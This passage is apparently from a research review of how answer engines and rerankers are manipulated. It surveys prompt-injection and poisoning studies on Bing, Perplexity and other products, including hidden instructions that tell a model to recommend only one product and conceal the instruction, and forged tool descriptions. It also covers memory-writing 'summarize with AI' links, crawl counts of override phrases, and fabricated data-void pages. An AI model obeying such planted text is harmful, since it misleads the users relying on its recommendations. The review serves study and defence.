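The lists were short as well. In the main text, the reranker reads ten candidates, although an appendix mentions forty. With forty, far fewer edited products would drop out at retrieval, and planted instructions might recover much of their success. The mix of targets was also artificial. Yin and colleagues chose the tenth-placed products so that exact matches, substitutes, complements and irrelevant products each made up a quarter. This let them compare the four kinds, and they found that CORE worked about equally well on all of them, while tree search did worse on irrelevant products. But it also meant there was little reason to recommend half the targets.

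None of the seven attacks is designed to get past a retriever, and an attacker who knew about the pipeline would adapt. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues found that unadapted injected instructions never reached the top results for ordinary queries on eleven collections, but that an attacker who also tailors the text to the retriever can bring retrieval close to 100%. Adapting to the reranker also helps. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a poisoning attack got its text into the top ten 73.2% of the time without using the reranker's scores and 79.4% of the time with them. The 14.7% success rate for planted instructions therefore applies to attackers who paste in a fixed text without adapting it to the pipeline.

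### Why the original papers reported larger gains

The lack of a full pipeline in CORE's original test explains little of the difference in results. Jin and colleagues, whose University of Illinois DREAM Lab also describes a commercial service built on the method, reported that CORE put the last of ten products first about 80% of the time. In the pipeline study's closest equivalent, the generator read ten products without a retriever or reranker, with the edited one listed last, and that product made the top three only about 30% of the time.

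One likely reason is that strong commercial models wrote and revised the texts in the original test, while an 8-billion-parameter model did so in the pipeline study. Another likely reason is that the targets differed. The tenth result of an Amazon search is probably still a reasonable answer to the query, so it may take little to make a ranker place it higher. In the pipeline study, the tenth product was the one the reranker had placed last, and half of these products were complements or irrelevant. Nobody has yet run CORE with a strong commercial model through a full pipeline, so it is unclear whether the 80% figure would fall, hold or rise.

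Tree search looks weaker in the benchmark partly because the two papers measure success differently. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked only the lowest-scoring product in each category and reported the share of the possible gain, between 58% and 96%. Nimase and colleagues attacked every product, including those with nothing to gain. On the shortened version of Pfrommer and colleagues' products, tree search scored 0.32 out of a possible 0.5 or so, about 64% of the possible gain. This is within the original range, even though the benchmark used a smaller writing model and did not allow commands.

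For the rewriting styles, the discrepancy is reversed. Puerto and colleagues found that adding quotations, citations or statistics had no effect on a retail product's rank with GPT-4o-mini. In Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as both writer and ranker, the same three styles gained the equivalent of 0.4 to 0.6 places in a list of ten. The two studies agree better on shared data. On the 60 items from C-SEO Bench, ranked by Llama-3.1-8B, content improvement and LLM guidance gained 0.18 and 0.17, while quotations, citations and statistics gained only 0.03 to 0.05. Puerto and colleagues also found that content improvement and LLM guidance worked best.

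The queries may explain much of the remaining difference. Puerto and colleagues used real questions and shopping searches, which give a ranker something to check each document against. Nimase and colleagues specified in their prompt only that the user is looking for a blender, a book or a web page. When ten blenders fit that request equally well, a quotation from a satisfied chef may be enough to determine their order.

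## Tests on commercial answer engines

Yin and colleagues' pipeline ran on one open model and a fixed set of Amazon listings. A commercial answer engine also has an index of the web, spam filters and prompts that outsiders can't see. To test all of these together, a researcher has to publish a web page and ask the engine a question. Such tests have changed the answers of Bing, Perplexity, ChatGPT and Google's AI products. In most, though, the researchers either told the engine which pages to read or chose a subject that almost no other page covered. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well planted text works on an ordinary query with good competing pages.

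### Invented cameras on Bing

The most detailed experiments, from the first half of 2024, are in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024). The researchers put 50 pages about made-up cameras, books and news stories on their own website. Some pages contained an instruction, in tiny white text that visitors wouldn't see, to recommend only that page's product and not to mention the instruction. Many of the instructions imitated the end of the search results and the start of a message from the developer. Greshake and colleagues had earlier attacked Bing Chat through a page that the user was visiting, but this attack only required the user to search.

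New pages on an obscure site don't rank well, so the team named the products in each query and told the engine to look for them on that site. This guaranteed that the planted pages were among the candidates and kept them out of other people's search results. It also meant that the test didn't measure whether the engine would have retrieved the pages without being directed to the site.

With two comparable cameras and no planted text, Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, always recommended both. After the researchers planted an instruction on one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Its recommendation rate was already 100% and could not rise, so the difference arose because Bing recommended the other camera less often. If the first camera's rate stayed at 100%, the other's fell to 40%.

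The team also asked Bing to choose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 59.4% of the time when they carried an instruction and 34.0% when they did not, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. The 34.0% does not seem to be a clean baseline because, according to the appendix, the only invented camera without an instruction in this comparison appeared alongside three others that had one. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from the other cameras' instructions.

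The wording of the question mattered too. When the user asked which camera was best to buy and the planted text used similar words, Bing mentioned only the attacker's camera in 36% of replies, compared with at most 9% otherwise. Nestaas and colleagues attribute this to the overlap in wording, in line with Wan and colleagues' finding that models favour text that closely matches the question. But the question also asks for a single camera, which alone could make Bing name only one.

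### Instructions on someone else's page

A planted instruction can also promote or suppress a different page. Nestaas and colleagues invented several news outlets and planted an instruction on one page for Bing to report only stories from another outlet, the Nachmittag Post. This worked in at most 25% of trials on Bing, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on a product's own page, and it worked more often on Perplexity. In 80% of the successful trials on Bing, the reply didn't mention the page that contained the instruction, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect it.

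The rate on Bing was probably low because the goal, silencing every other outlet at once, was difficult. When the team instead planted a claim that one story was a hoax, Bing dropped that story about as reliably as it had promoted the cameras. Those attacks were easy to notice because the planted page was presented as news about the supposed hoax.

The attack on behalf of the Nachmittag Post succeeded most often when the planted page was the last one Bing read. Yin and colleagues later found that their reranker similarly favored the last slot. A page near the bottom of the results can therefore still be useful to an attacker if the engine reads that far down.

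Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot about popular search topics from 2023, such as films, recipes and stadiums, and looked up the rank of each page it read in Bing's ordinary search index. In half of the searches, Copilot had read at least one page from outside the top ten. It also read pages in nearly the same order as the index ranked them, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A site owner could therefore have used ordinary search engine optimization to get Copilot to read a page without reaching the first page of results.

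### One test against the top search result

Nestaas and colleagues ran one small test without telling the engine where to look. They added a footnote to their research lab's GitHub page with an instruction to call that page the only reliable source about the lab and to leave out the lab's official website. They then asked the engine about the lab. The official website was the top search result, and the GitHub page was near the top.

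They ran the query ten times on Perplexity with each of three models:

| Model used by Perplexity | Runs in which it read the GitHub page | Repeated the planted claim | Never cited the official site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's default | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Omni | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The team recorded whether the model had read the page, so the table separates the search step from the model's response, which most live tests mix together. The search step missed the page in 7 of the 30 runs, and the model repeated the claim in all of the other 23. Claude 3 Opus cited the official site in five runs, but in four of them it was warning that the site couldn't be trusted.

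Bing Copilot also called the GitHub page the best source in all five of its runs, though in its own words. It usually left out the official site as well. Nestaas and colleagues give no figures for the same query without the footnote, so it is unclear how much the footnote contributed to this.

This tests competition better than the camera experiments did, because the planted text discredited the top-ranked page. But the GitHub page belonged to the lab, and an engine has some reason to rely on an organisation's own page to identify its genuine website. An outsider's page would also have had to rank higher in the search results first. The numbers are small, and the only subject was a research group with few pages about it.

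### Descriptions of tools

An assistant that can call outside software, such as a news service or a flight timetable, chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, so it too selects among texts written by competing suppliers. Nestaas and colleagues wrote descriptions for several news tools and gave them to Claude 3 and GPT-4 through the companies' APIs. The tools ran locally and were never available to the public, so this tested commercial models but not a live tool store.

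A tool with a manipulated description was up to 7.2 times as likely as a comparable competitor to be selected. In some cases, manipulation raised the selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Claude 3 Opus normally preferred a tool that promised balanced news from several providers, but it chose a single broadcaster's tool when that tool's description was manipulated.

Ordinary praise, such as a claim to be the best source of news, made little difference. The descriptions that worked accused the makers of all the other tools of serious crimes and warned that each call to those tools would earn their makers money, claims that would be out of place in normal marketing copy.

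Nestaas and colleagues report that such exaggerated claims work without an explicit instruction to select the tool. They also report that greeting Bing's assistant by name and promoting the product was sometimes enough. Their printed examples don't fully support either finding, because the news description ends with an instruction about which tool to use, and the greeting to Bing includes instructions to recommend no other camera and to hide the message. The tests therefore don't show how well persuasion alone worked on these products.

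### Product texts carried over to Perplexity

Pfrommer and colleagues tested whether planted text refined on one company's model would work on another's. They took the texts their tree search had produced for GPT-4 Turbo, one for each of 50 kinds of product, and repeated each text 15 times across a copy of the product's web page. They hosted the copies on their own server under random names. They then gave eight page addresses at a time to Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that can read web pages, and asked it to rank the products.

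The promoted products rose by an average of 2.9 places out of eight, or 54% of the possible gain. The same texts had raised products by 5.0 places, or 83% of the possible gain, on GPT-4 Turbo. Some loss was expected because the texts hadn't been refined on Sonar, and the weakest product for GPT-4 Turbo wasn't always the weakest for Sonar. Perplexity's software may also have cut up or summarized the pages before the model read them, though repeating the text made it likely that at least one copy would remain. The experiment can't separate the effects of these causes.

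Perplexity's full search product had no programming interface, so Pfrommer and colleagues tested it by hand in May 2024. They gave it the URLs of three blender pages, rotating their order. Without planted text, Perplexity hesitated to recommend any of the three and drew on other sites. With planted text on the page for a Smeg blender, it consistently recommended the Smeg. Two replies repeated word for word an opening sentence that the planted text had specified. This is good evidence that the text caused the change, since the model was unlikely to write the same sentence by chance, but the researchers call the demonstration anecdotal.

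The results show that Perplexity's software did not remove planted text from a page or stop the model from acting on it. Because the user supplied the addresses of all these pages, the results don't show whether Perplexity would have found them itself.

### Search spam and text aimed at the generator

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) did include the search step. Its main result, as summarized in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), is that the engines' retrieval systems remove classical search spam, but manipulation aimed at the generator still works.

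*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, a post by the security company Netcraft, describes what appears to be the same study. It reports that two techniques, a rewritten form of query stuffing and dividing text into segments, doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. Both probably help the content get retrieved as well as influence the generator. Repeating the query helped product listings survive retrieval in Yin and colleagues' pipeline, and an engine that splits pages into passages may find a self-contained segment more easily than the same words spread through a long page.

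A doubling is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%. The word "resilience" in the title suggests that the engines stopped much of what the team tried.

In June 2026, the security company Lasso announced research on what it calls GEO poisoning, in which its researchers used ordinary optimization techniques on a normal-looking website to get a fabricated medical claim into AI-generated answers, without hidden code or prompt injection. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), an interview with Lasso's Eliya Saban, reports success rates of 98% "in some cases". Underhill (2026) also covered the work in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*. The 98% is a maximum from a company that sells protection against such attacks, so it should not be read as a typical rate. Its significance also depends on the claim,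 because it is harder to get an answer engine to repeat a false statement about a drug when it has a hundred good pages on that drug than to get it to repeat one about an obscure remedy when it has only a single page.

### Topics with few competing sources

Suppose the seller of the loud coffee grinder makes up a name for its motor and publishes the only page that explains the term. A customer who asks an answer engine about that motor will get the seller's account, because the retriever has no competing pages to find. Researchers call a topic like this a data void. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* explains that a chatbot answering questions about such topics often lacks the reference points to check an unusual source.

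BBC reporter Thomas Germain ran the best-known test in February 2026, after a tip that people were already influencing chatbots by publishing articles on their own sites. He told Scientific American that he wrote an article for his personal website, which gets little traffic, about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article ranked him first and described a South Dakota contest that never took place. According to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), it took about 20 minutes to write, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating it as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude reportedly was not fooled.

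The demonstration shows that a new page can reach an answer quickly, even on a site with a small audience. But it is a single case, chosen to be easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost no one searched for the topic, according to Google's data, so no one else had a reason to write about it. A similar article about the best laptops would have competed with thousands of reviews. The public mostly hears about demonstrations like this when they work, so they are a poor guide to how often the trick fails.

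An earlier experiment used an invented eye disease, "bixonimania". ThePrint reports that the researcher posted two fake preprints under the name of a nonexistent author at a nonexistent university. Within weeks, by mid-April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as relatively rare, Gemini was advising people to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity was giving its prevalence as one in 90,000. The preprints contained many warnings. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated outright that it was made up. Some scientists also cited the preprints despite these warnings.

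Neither experiment needed a command to the model. The engines found a source that appeared to answer the question and summarized it. They gave a confident answer from one or two unreliable sources and missed obvious signs that those sources were false.

Engines also differ in how they treat the same text. The Decoder tested three of them on "Kyloren syndrome", a condition from a parody paper about mitochondria. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented it as medical fact. Perplexity didn't cite the paper and instead discussed the psychology of the Star Wars character Kylo Ren. ChatGPT's search identified the source as satire. Success on one engine is therefore weak evidence about the others, even when the planted page has almost no competition.

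It is harder to say how common such topics are. BGR cites Google's estimate that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. But a new combination of words is not necessarily a new topic, and a search for a quiet grinder for a houseboat will still return ordinary grinder reviews. BGR also reports Google's claim that its AI Overviews are 99% free of spam. An average over all searches could be that high even if planted pages did much better on the few topics that no other pages covered.

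BGR also mentions a December 2025 analysis by Ahrefs, a marketing firm, of more than 1,000 blog posts that ChatGPT cited when making recommendations. Nearly 80% had been updated that year. If ChatGPT prefers recent pages, a newly planted page would have an advantage even on a crowded topic. But the analysis covers only posts that ChatGPT cited, and those it didn't cite may have been just as recent.

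### Why contested queries are hard to test

Nestaas and colleagues confined their product tests to their own site and invented the products to avoid misleading real users. The next experiment would plant a page on a popular subject, such as the best laptop or the side effects of a common drug, and record how often each engine finds it, cites it and changes its answer, but it would mislead people if it worked.

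A Cornell team studied research agents, systems that run many searches and write a report. In June 2026, 404 Media reported the team's finding that a single planted Reddit comment could influence an agent's output for a whole group of related queries. This team also did not test the attack on ChatGPT Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research. Search Engine Journal explains that the team could not have ethically planted text in their sources, so it only measured what these products cite.

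Citation rates suggest that exposure to planted text varies between products. According to 404 Media, nearly a quarter of the agents' citations came from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where users write the content. Search Engine Journal puts the figure at 12.1% for Gemini and says OpenAI's tool used such sites far less. A comment planted on Reddit has fewer chances to influence an agent that rarely cites the site, but citation rates can't show how the model would react to the comment after reading it.

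### Whether the effects last

An engine's developer can change the index, the model or the prompt at any time, usually without announcing it. Nestaas and colleagues noticed one such change in Bing Copilot. Before 11 April 2024, it read their pages as extracts of at most 400 characters, one page per search. After that date, it read thousands of characters per page and several pages per search. The team could no longer control exactly which planted pages Bing read, and the same code stopped giving the same results.

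This doesn't mean the attack stopped working. A longer extract could make a short instruction less prominent, as the laboratory results on longer documents suggest, but it could also leave room for a longer instruction. The team notified Microsoft in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building more protection. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Bing or Perplexity experiments on later versions. The models tested are now more than two years old, so the results describe how those products behaved in early 2024.

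The evidence from empty topics covers longer periods but is less systematic. On 24 February 2026, The Donut reported that the hot dog article still worked on Google's AI Overviews. A day later, an anonymous reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that called the hot dog article deliberately fake. Answers about bixonimania also changed after the researcher revealed the experiment, according to NDTV.

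In both cases, publicity may have changed the answers without any improvement in the engines. Grok's answer described Germain's demonstration, which it could do only because people had written about it. Once news sites covered the hoaxes, an engine could find an accurate page about each by an ordinary search. To find out whether an engine has become harder to fool, a researcher would have to test it on a planted page that nobody has exposed yet.

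## Manipulation observed on the open web, and the rules against it

Website owners have put thousands of instructions to language models on public pages, but only about a tenth of those researchers have counted are meant to promote something. Most are requests for nonsense, orders not to reuse the content, or attempts to expose the model as a bot. Researchers identify these instructions by their wording, so they would miss the persuasive rewriting that worked best in the pipeline tests.

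### Instructions in 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news stories that only quoted such phrases. Removing these left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million.

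To study what the instructions were for, the team added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected machines directly. This brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the model, usually by asking for corrupted output such as random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to identify bots. Reputation manipulation, the category closest to ranking, had 1,521. The table shows its parts, which overlap because an instruction can have several aims.

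| Aim | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
| Make the model cite the page | 542 | 541 | 2 |
| Force a positive review | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| Insert links to a site | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 | 40 | 23 |

One host apparently accounts for all but one of the citation demands. It repeated the same text on 540 pages, telling the model to treat the page as the authority on its subject and to trust no other source. This site therefore supplied more than a third of the reputation category. Counting hosts instead of pages avoids that distortion but creates another, because a marketplace with many sellers counts as one host.

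Even if all the pages in the reputation category had come from Common Crawl, they would make up only about one in a million of its pages. But the pages that compete for a shopping query aren't a random sample of the web. Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates of injection on shopping and job-listing sites than on most others, including some popular ones.

About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, information a server sends along with a page. A reranker that reads only the page's text would never receive them.

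### Surveys by Google and Palo Alto Networks

Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place in its document, and reviewed the results by hand. They found websites trying to make AI assistants promote their business over others, including one with an elaborate instruction that seemed to come from automated marketing software.

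The post doesn't give the number of such sites. Its main figure is a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Google separates these from search engine optimization, so the rise isn't evidence that ranking manipulation is growing.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own monitoring data. The most common aims of the planted text were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Ranking manipulation was not in the top three, so its share was at most 9.5%. In one case, the planted text promoted a phishing site that impersonated a well-known betting platform.

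The surveys disagree about how often people hide these instructions. Plain visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236 of their 15,387 instructions were visible to a reader of the page. The teams drew on different data, so neither share is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

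Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, part of a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers found them by examining links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites.

The technique works in a different way from text in a candidate document:

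1. A website adds a button that offers to summarize the page with AI.
2. The button's link opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in.
3. The prompt asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saves this to its memory, later answers may favour the company, even in unrelated conversations.

The reranker's candidates don't have to contain any planted text. The instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from retrieved documents could still follow it. But each click can affect only one person's assistant, while a planted product description can reach every shopper whose search retrieves it.

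Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET and website plugins, that are marketed as helping a site "build presence in AI memory". They take little skill to use, which may explain why so many ordinary businesses use them. Microsoft found 31 companies in two months of email, and Khodayari and colleagues found 35 hosts promoting content or products. The methods are too different to compare these counts, but businesses that want AI recommendations evidently don't rely only on hidden text in pages.

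Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instruction. It found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot. Some of the 50 prompts may therefore never have worked.

### The trade in AI visibility

Companies also pay marketing firms to get them into AI answers, mostly through ordinary-looking text. Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal described one such firm, First Page Sage, in a column republished by Mint. The firm writes a "brand authority statement" for each client and places it on at least ten websites, which typically belong to its other clients. If a hot tub maker wanted to be the answer when someone asks for the best hot tub for sciatica, several company blogs would describe its product as the highest-rated for that condition.

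Unlike most of the laboratory attacks, this does not require any change to the seller's own page. If an answer engine retrieved several of the blogs, they would appear to agree independently unless the engine detected that the sites belong to clients of the same marketing firm.

A company can do something similar alone by publishing a list of the best products in its field with its own at the top. Thomas Germain's article about hot dog eating was a joke version of such a list. According to the column, a comment on a forum such as Reddit can also help, but a review in an independent news outlet has more influence.

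First Page Sage's chief executive, Evan Bailyn, told Mims that his clients now get an average of 44% of their referrals from AI, whereas a year earlier 90% of such traffic came from Google. These are the firm's own figures, about companies that pay it to increase their referrals from AI. They don't show how many referrals the clients would have had without the planted statements. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimated more broadly that chatbot links brought websites over 230 million visits a month, three times as many as a year before. That growth shows why companies want to appear in AI answers, but not whether the paid methods work.

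Mims's evidence is that chatbots name Bailyn or his firm when asked for the leading authorities on generative engine optimization. But firms that sell the service probably write much of what exists on the subject, so there may be few competing sources. Bailyn also said that one client wanted ChatGPT to stop describing the company as based in China, but he couldn't change the answer because major news outlets had already reported the company's origins. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Mims that a model is easier to sway on subjects it knows less about. This fits the live experiments, which mostly succeeded on topics with almost no other pages.

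### Why the counts show attempts and miss fluent text

A scan can show that a page contains an instruction, but not that a search system retrieved the page or that a model obeyed. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would obey 100 of the instructions they had found. They asked 13 models to summarize the affected pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models read pages as plain text. For closed commercial models, it was 0.6% across all formats.

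These rates are far below the 90% or more that planted instructions often achieved against rerankers in the laboratory. But the task was different, and most of the instructions probably weren't promotional. Some runs failed because the page was too long for the model. In others, the model may never have received the instruction, because converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and hidden comments. The result is good evidence that typical instructions on the web are weak, but it doesn't show how a reranker would respond to the 1,040 promotional ones.

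Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. Their persistence doesn't show that the instructions worked, since leaving a line of text on a page takes no effort and the owner may have no way to check whether it works.

Successful manipulation would also be harder to count. Suppose the seller of the loud coffee grinder replaces its description with a fluent argument that a strong motor finishes sooner. The new text contains no command, no hidden formatting and none of the 3,963 phrases. A researcher comparing it with an archived version would see only that the seller had rewritten its advertising, as sellers often do. If sales rose, the seller would have no reason to explain why.

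In their crawl study, Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found try to override the model's task, and they conclude that attackers use direct commands instead of subtle persuasion. But the team searched for phrases typical of commands, so a high share was almost guaranteed. They describe their count as a lower bound that may miss implicit, disguised and non-English text. Nobody knows how much of the web's ordinary sales copy was written to influence a language model.

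### What the search companies forbid

Google's spam policy has long applied to attempts to manipulate its search rankings. On 15 May 2026, the company added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the sentence defining spam, which Gizmodo notes did not previously mention AI. Google described the change as a clarification, according to PPC Land (2026). The existing rules now explicitly cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. A site that breaks them can rank lower or disappear from the results.

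The policy applies more clearly to some kinds of planted text than to others. Google prohibits white text on a white background, text with a font size of zero and off-screen text when they are meant to manipulate search engines. A hidden instruction to rank the grinder-cleaning brush first would clearly break this rule. Repeating "quiet electric coffee grinder" until it sounds unnatural would count as keyword stuffing.

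Paid praise is harder to classify. The policy prohibits buying links to gain rank, including links in paid articles, but allows them if the publisher adds a tag that marks the link as sponsored. The tag signals to Google's ranking system not to credit the link, but a language model can still read and repeat the praise around it. A statement that a hot tub is the best for sciatica doesn't need a link, so the rules on links might not apply to it. Google could still treat the statement as spam under the general definition, but would have to decide that the aim was to manipulate its systems.

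The same uncertainty applies to fluent rewriting and to lists in which a company ranks itself first. The policy page doesn't name either practice. Most marketing copy is meant to influence someone, and the policy has no test for when influencing a model becomes manipulation.

Google also has a rule about pages that an outside company places on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's reputation, such as casino advertising on a medical site. Google can penalize these pages manually for searchers outside the European Economic Area, but for those within it, Google may rank the pages separately from the rest of the site instead of penalizing them.

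OpenAI told Mims that it takes steps to detect, disrupt and expose sources that have low credibility or seem to be part of covert influence campaigns. That description fits propaganda better than a shop's product page, and OpenAI didn't say in that statement what happens to a business that plants text. Microsoft compares recommendation poisoning to adware. It says that Copilot filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content and lets users delete saved memories. Microsoft did not name the 31 companies or announce any penalty for them.

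Google's policy page doesn't list any sites penalized for manipulating AI answers. The company notifies the owners of penalized sites through their own accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it enforces the rule.

### The law on fake reviews

Invented reviews are illegal in the United States and the European Union, regardless of a search company's policy. A US Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating or buying reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. The rule applies whether a person or a language model wrote the text. The review in Jin and colleagues' air fryer example, which claims six months of use, would break this rule if a seller published it.

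The rule may not cover text that only a model reads. It defines a testimonial partly by what consumers are likely to believe, and consumers can't form a belief about a review in invisible type. A regulator could still invoke the general ban on deceptive practices, arguing that the text deceived shoppers through the recommendation it produced.

The same rule prohibits a business from presenting a website it controls as an independent source of reviews of its own products. A grinder company that secretly ran a "best grinders" site could violate the rule. Publishing the same list openly on the company's own blog would not hide who controls the site, but any false claims in the list could still be unlawful.

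In the European Union, amendments to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive that have applied since May 2022 ban traders from submitting false consumer reviews or paying others to do so. The directive lists these practices as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that a review changed anyone's decision, which may make the ban easier to apply to text aimed at a model. The same list includes paid promotion in editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear, which could cover some bought articles.

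Neither ban on fake reviews would stop the seller of the loud grinder from publishing an argument in which every sentence is true. General rules on misleading advertising might apply if the argument left out something important, such as the noise. But those rules apply equally to advertisements for human readers, and they don't require a seller to disclose that it wrote the text to persuade a language model.

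## Theory and tests of many publishers manipulating at once

Most experiments on planted text change one document and leave its rivals alone. Real competitors can respond, and one seller can only move up the ranking if another moves down. The few tests with several manipulators suggest that the average gain shrinks as more join in. In one of these tests, the model often stopped recommending anything.

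### Two sellers

Nestaas and colleagues argue that planted text creates a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if neither does. In an invented example, 100 customers a week ask an answer engine for a coffee grinder, and two sellers compete for them. Planting text costs a seller the equivalent of five sales a week. Each cell in the table gives weekly sales minus that cost, for the first seller and then the second.

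| | Second seller holds back | Second seller attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First seller holds back | 50 / 50 | 10 / 85 |
| First seller attacks | 85 / 10 | 29 / 29 |

Counting the cost of the planted text as lost sales, the first seller can go from 50 sales to 85 by attacking if the second holds back, and from 10 to 29 if the second also attacks. Both therefore attack, and each ends up with 29 instead of 50. Of the 42 sales they lose between them, 10 are the cost of the planted text and 32 are from customers who don't buy because the engine's answers have got worse.

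### Four sellers on Bing and Perplexity

To test this, Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus (through Perplexity) to recommend one of four invented products, and planted instructions on zero to four of the product pages. They report that a seller always had a reason to attack, because attacking raised its recommendation rate above its competitors', but that all four sellers were recommended less often than when nobody attacked. Claude often refused to recommend any product when it read several planted instructions.

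This doesn't quite establish a dilemma, because a seller deciding whether to attack has to compare its own rate before and after, not its lead over competitors. The published chart prints four numbers for each engine, apparently one for each step from no attackers to four, but the main text doesn't explain them. They are 0.00, +0.32, +0.28 and −0.16 for Bing, and −0.05, +0.17, −0.07 and −0.99 for Claude. If they show how a seller's own rate changes when it joins the attackers, the second and third sellers gained on Bing but the fourth lost 16 percentage points. On Claude only the second gained, and the fourth lost 99 points, presumably because Claude had been recommending the one page without an instruction. On that reading, when the other three sellers are already attacking, the fourth does better not to join them.

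The pattern recurred with other products, though how much sellers lost depended on the model. In tests with books, Nestaas and colleagues found that when an engine recommended only one title, that title's page almost always had a planted instruction. With news tools, a single attacker could draw Claude 3 Opus away from the neutral tool it normally chose, but when several attacked, Claude went back to that tool or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral tool, so an honest supplier can't count on benefiting when its rivals attack each other. The Bing results predate Microsoft's changes to counter these attacks.

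### Ten publishers rewriting at once

Puerto and colleagues ran a similar test using rewritten documents instead of instructions. They took the two styles that had worked best for a single publisher, LLM guidance and content improvement, and applied each to between one and ten documents per query. The queries were about retail products and video games, and GPT-4o-mini was the engine. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more documents used the style and approached zero when all of them did.

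The result when every publisher adopts is partly arithmetic, because if ten documents fill ten places, their average change in rank has to be zero, however good the rewriting is. The average also covers only adopters, so it doesn't show what happens to publishers who don't rewrite. A simple model gives a rough idea of the effect on them. It assumes that LLM guidance gains a lone adopter 0.36 places, as it did in retail, that this gain comes equally from each of its nine rivals, and that two adopters cancel each other out.

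| Adopters out of ten | Average change for adopters | Average change for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 9 | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

The adopters' gain disappears, but the incentive to adopt stays the same. When nine publishers have rewritten their pages, the tenth loses 0.36 places and can recover all of that by rewriting too. A seller who reads that the gains have disappeared could wrongly conclude that it's safe to stop rewriting.

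Puerto and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, while Nestaas and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma. If all publishers rewrite honestly, they lose only the effort they put into rewriting, and readers may get clearer pages, but if they all plant instructions, the engine's answers also get worse.

### Publishers who learn from the ranking

Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and colleagues have studied contests like these, which they call competitive search, including contests with rankers that take no instructions. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for these contests, describes the usual format. Each publisher starts with a document for a given query. In every round, the publishers edit their documents, then see the new ranking and one another's text before editing again.

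*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) treats documents as the publishers' strategies. Some of this work assumes a single-peaked ranking function, meaning that one document is ideal and others score lower the further they are from it. For example, repeating "grinder" might raise a page's score up to a point and then lower it. Publishers who don't know where the peak is can try to minimize their regret, the most they could lose compared with the best edit they could have made. *Competitive Retrieval* cites an earlier result showing that, in that case, there is an equilibrium in which publishers copy content from documents that previously ranked first.

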